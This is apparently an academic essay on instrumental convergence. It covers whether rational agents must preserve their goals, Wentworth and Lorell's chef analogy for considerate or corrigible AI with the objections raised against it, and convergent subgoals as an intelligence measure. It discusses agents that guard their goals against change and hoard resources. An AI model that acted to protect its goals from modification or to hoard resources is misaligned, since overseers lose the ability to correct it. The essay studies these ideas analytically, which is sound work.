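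They claim that instrumental rationality doesn't prohibit an agent from dropping its goals. They don't predict that agents will do so, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. An agent might have other reasons to keep a goal, such as moral ones, but the convergence argument is supposed to work for any rational agent, whatever it cares about.

The best reply is that the mistake happens before the agent loses the goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows pressing is necessary. Southan and colleagues answer that abandoning a goal can't make her fail at it while she still has it, since the failure comes afterwards. But means-end coherence is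 about taking necessary means, so Marian can be incoherent on the first day whatever happens on the second.

Broome's wide-scope formula suggests that each side is partly right. Someone who intends an end can restore coherence by giving it up, so the formula allows Marian to decide on the first day that she no longer wants a blue wall. She violates it, however, if at her last chance to press the button she still intends to have a blue wall and believes that she must intend to press, but doesn't intend to.

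Expected utility lets us compare keeping a goal with dropping it, which coherence does not. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips today and can then either keep its goal or switch to wanting cakes. Tomorrow it will make ten of whichever it wants.

| | Scored by today's goal | Scored each day by that day's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the goal | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to cakes | 10 | 20 |

An agent that uses today's goal to evaluate the whole future has a clear reason not to switch goals. One that scores each day by the goal it will have that day has no such reason, and would switch to any goal that was easier to achieve. The usual argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent scores the future by today's goal. Most people mean this by having a goal about the future, but an agent can be skilled at finding means without evaluating plans this way.

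Even an agent that judges outcomes by its current goal may have reason to change that goal. Bostrom mentions an agent that makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets others verify this, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. An agent might also delete part of its utility function to save storage if that part is very unlikely ever to matter. In Gallow's example, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but each press makes her want to press the right one instead, and pressing that one changes her back. If she protected her goal by never pressing the left button, she would never achieve any of it.

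### The shared kitchen

Convergence can cause conflict, since agents with different ends will want the same resources. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence could also make agents considerate. They build on the example of the cook who fetches cocoa without ruining the oven, because a subgoal comes with limits that a terminal goal lacks.

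In the next version of the example, the cook is a restaurant chef whose only terminal value is the restaurant's long-term success. When a customer orders a chocolate cake, baking it becomes a subgoal. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to look after tools and ingredients that any dish might need. Other chefs are also at work, so leftover eggs should go back where colleagues will look for them. Clean plates, empty counters and money are convergent subgoals. The chef keeps them available to everyone, and may even wipe down a counter for someone else, whereas a chef who cared only about one cake might grab them all in advance.

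This resembles corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has no terminal goal and avoids interfering with convergent subgoals anywhere in the world. Since most people's plans depend on much the same things, such an AI would mostly stay out of everyone's way, whatever their ends. It would also behave predictably and let others see what it was doing.

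The commenter Raelifin objects that the chefs are considerate because they share an end. Agents who know they are working towards the same thing have reason to coordinate whether or not subgoals are involved. Suppose taking over a second counter would make the cake better by 1 and a colleague's soup worse by 3. A chef who values the restaurant counts both, for a total of −2, and leaves the counter alone. Now suppose the chef is in a baking contest, where the cake is a means to the prize and the soup belongs to a rival. Harm to the soup no longer counts against taking the counter, so the total is at least +1 and the chef takes it. The cake is instrumental in both cases, so only the shared end explains why the first chef holds back. Wentworth and Lorell themselves allow that the restaurant chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city.

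The reply to Raelifin in the discussion is that the hope lies in shared limits rather than a shared end. If subgoals for many different ends come with roughly the same limits, an agent could follow those limits without knowing or sharing anyone's ends. It might still fill a region with batteries and robots, but only in ways that left them easy for others to use. This doesn't fully answer Raelifin's question of why an agent with money in its pocket would let anyone else spend it. An agent could follow a widely useful rule by excluding others, just as a cook could keep the counters clear by locking everyone else out of the kitchen.

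Another commenter compares the limits to prices. A single planner too busy to coordinate every robot at once could give iron ore and robot-hours internal prices, so that each part of the plan would use them only where they were worth the price. Respecting the limits would be like respecting property rights in this imaginary market. The comparison is helpful, but it leaves the same gap, because prices can prevent waste without settling who should own what to begin with. Under standard assumptions, economists can prove that suitable prices will support any efficient division of goods, including one that leaves some people with almost nothing.

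Two examples from the discussion show how much depends on whose subgoals count. A camper's friends played loud dance music in the woods at night and thought it harmless because there was nobody for hundreds of metres, but the camper worried about the sleeping squirrels and pigeons. Likewise, the chefs' habits do very little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. One commenter suggests that designers would still have to specify whom an AI should care about, but perhaps much less precisely than they would have to specify a complete set of human values. This more modest claim seems easier to defend than the idea of dropping terminal goals altogether.

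Even a shared end doesn't always protect other people's subgoals. A head chef may close the restaurant for months to add more seats, and the other chefs can't cook or earn their wages in the meantime. Limits that forbade all such disruption would sometimes prevent improvements, so they would need some way to judge when it was worthwhile. Raelifin expects fixed limits to be either so strict that they paralyse the agent or so loose that it can get around them. Raelifin prefers an agent that stops and asks the person in charge when an action looks unusually hard to reverse, though an AI with only instrumental goals may not have a person in charge.

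The argument is weakest where agents oppose each other. In a war, each side's subgoals include thwarting the other's, and bombs also destroy much else. Each side also has reason to hide its plans and hoard supplies, unlike a chef who puts the eggs back in their usual place. Another commenter says the argument fails once any agent is powerful enough to ignore everyone else. That is true if agents hold back only because they fear retaliation. Restraint built into how an agent chooses its actions could survive such an advantage, but designers would have to put it there, since convergence alone doesn't guarantee it.

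Wentworth and Lorell propose training an AI to achieve goals alongside many copies of itself or other systems, and seeing what it learns. If all of them shared the same goal, the experiment would show only whether the AI learned to leave shared resources free for agents with that goal. To test the larger claim, experimenters would also have to place it among agents with other goals and check whether it still did so when it gained nothing.

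### Measuring intelligence by convergent subgoals

If most ends call for the same means, success at getting those means might serve as a measure of intelligence. This measure is attractive because it needs no fixed goal. Legg and Hutter score agents by how much reward they collect, so a brilliant maker of paperclips that ignored the reward would score badly for failing at a goal it doesn't have. But a paperclip maker and a staple maker would both need energy, and one could compare how well they obtain it. On this proposal, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent subgoals. "Tends to" allows for bad luck, much as Legg and Hutter's average over environments does.

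The measure might also help to identify what an agent values. A mouse's brain probably doesn't contain a readable utility function, but researchers could compare agents that are equally good at convergent subgoals. Any remaining differences in behaviour could reflect different ends. This is difficult because changing an agent's ends can easily damage its intelligence too. Suppose an agent's value function gives 5 to going left, 3 to going right, and therefore 5 to the starting point. If someone lowers the value of going left to 1 and changes nothing else, the starting point is now worth 3, but the agent still rates it at 5 and may go out of its way to return there.

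One objection is that convergent subgoals matter only when an agent will act again later, while an agent can show intelligence in a single move. A program that answers one maths question and then stops has no use for money or a longer life. The reply is that the tasks people care most about, such as inventing a new technology, take many steps. This is a fair defence of the measure as a way to assess risky or ambitious agents, but not as a general definition of intelligence.

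The measure also favors some ends over others. A very impatient agent gathers little energy because it wants results now, and an agent whose goal is to stop existing gathers none. Both would score badly even if they chose perfectly. Gallow's milk AI would score lower than a rival that built a power station first, even though the rival would deliver the milk years late.

The agent that hoarded keys has the opposite problem. Keys are the closest thing to a convergent subgoal in its world, so ranking agents by how many keys they held would have put it above an agent that took only the keys it needed and opened the chests sooner.

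One alternative is to count how many different goals a system could learn to reach, regardless of which goal it has now. A system gets no credit for hoarding under this measure, but the measure is hard to apply to an agent whose goal can't be separated from the rest of it. For example, a paperclip maximizer will never steer towards a world without paperclips, even if it has the ability, unless someone can replace its goal.
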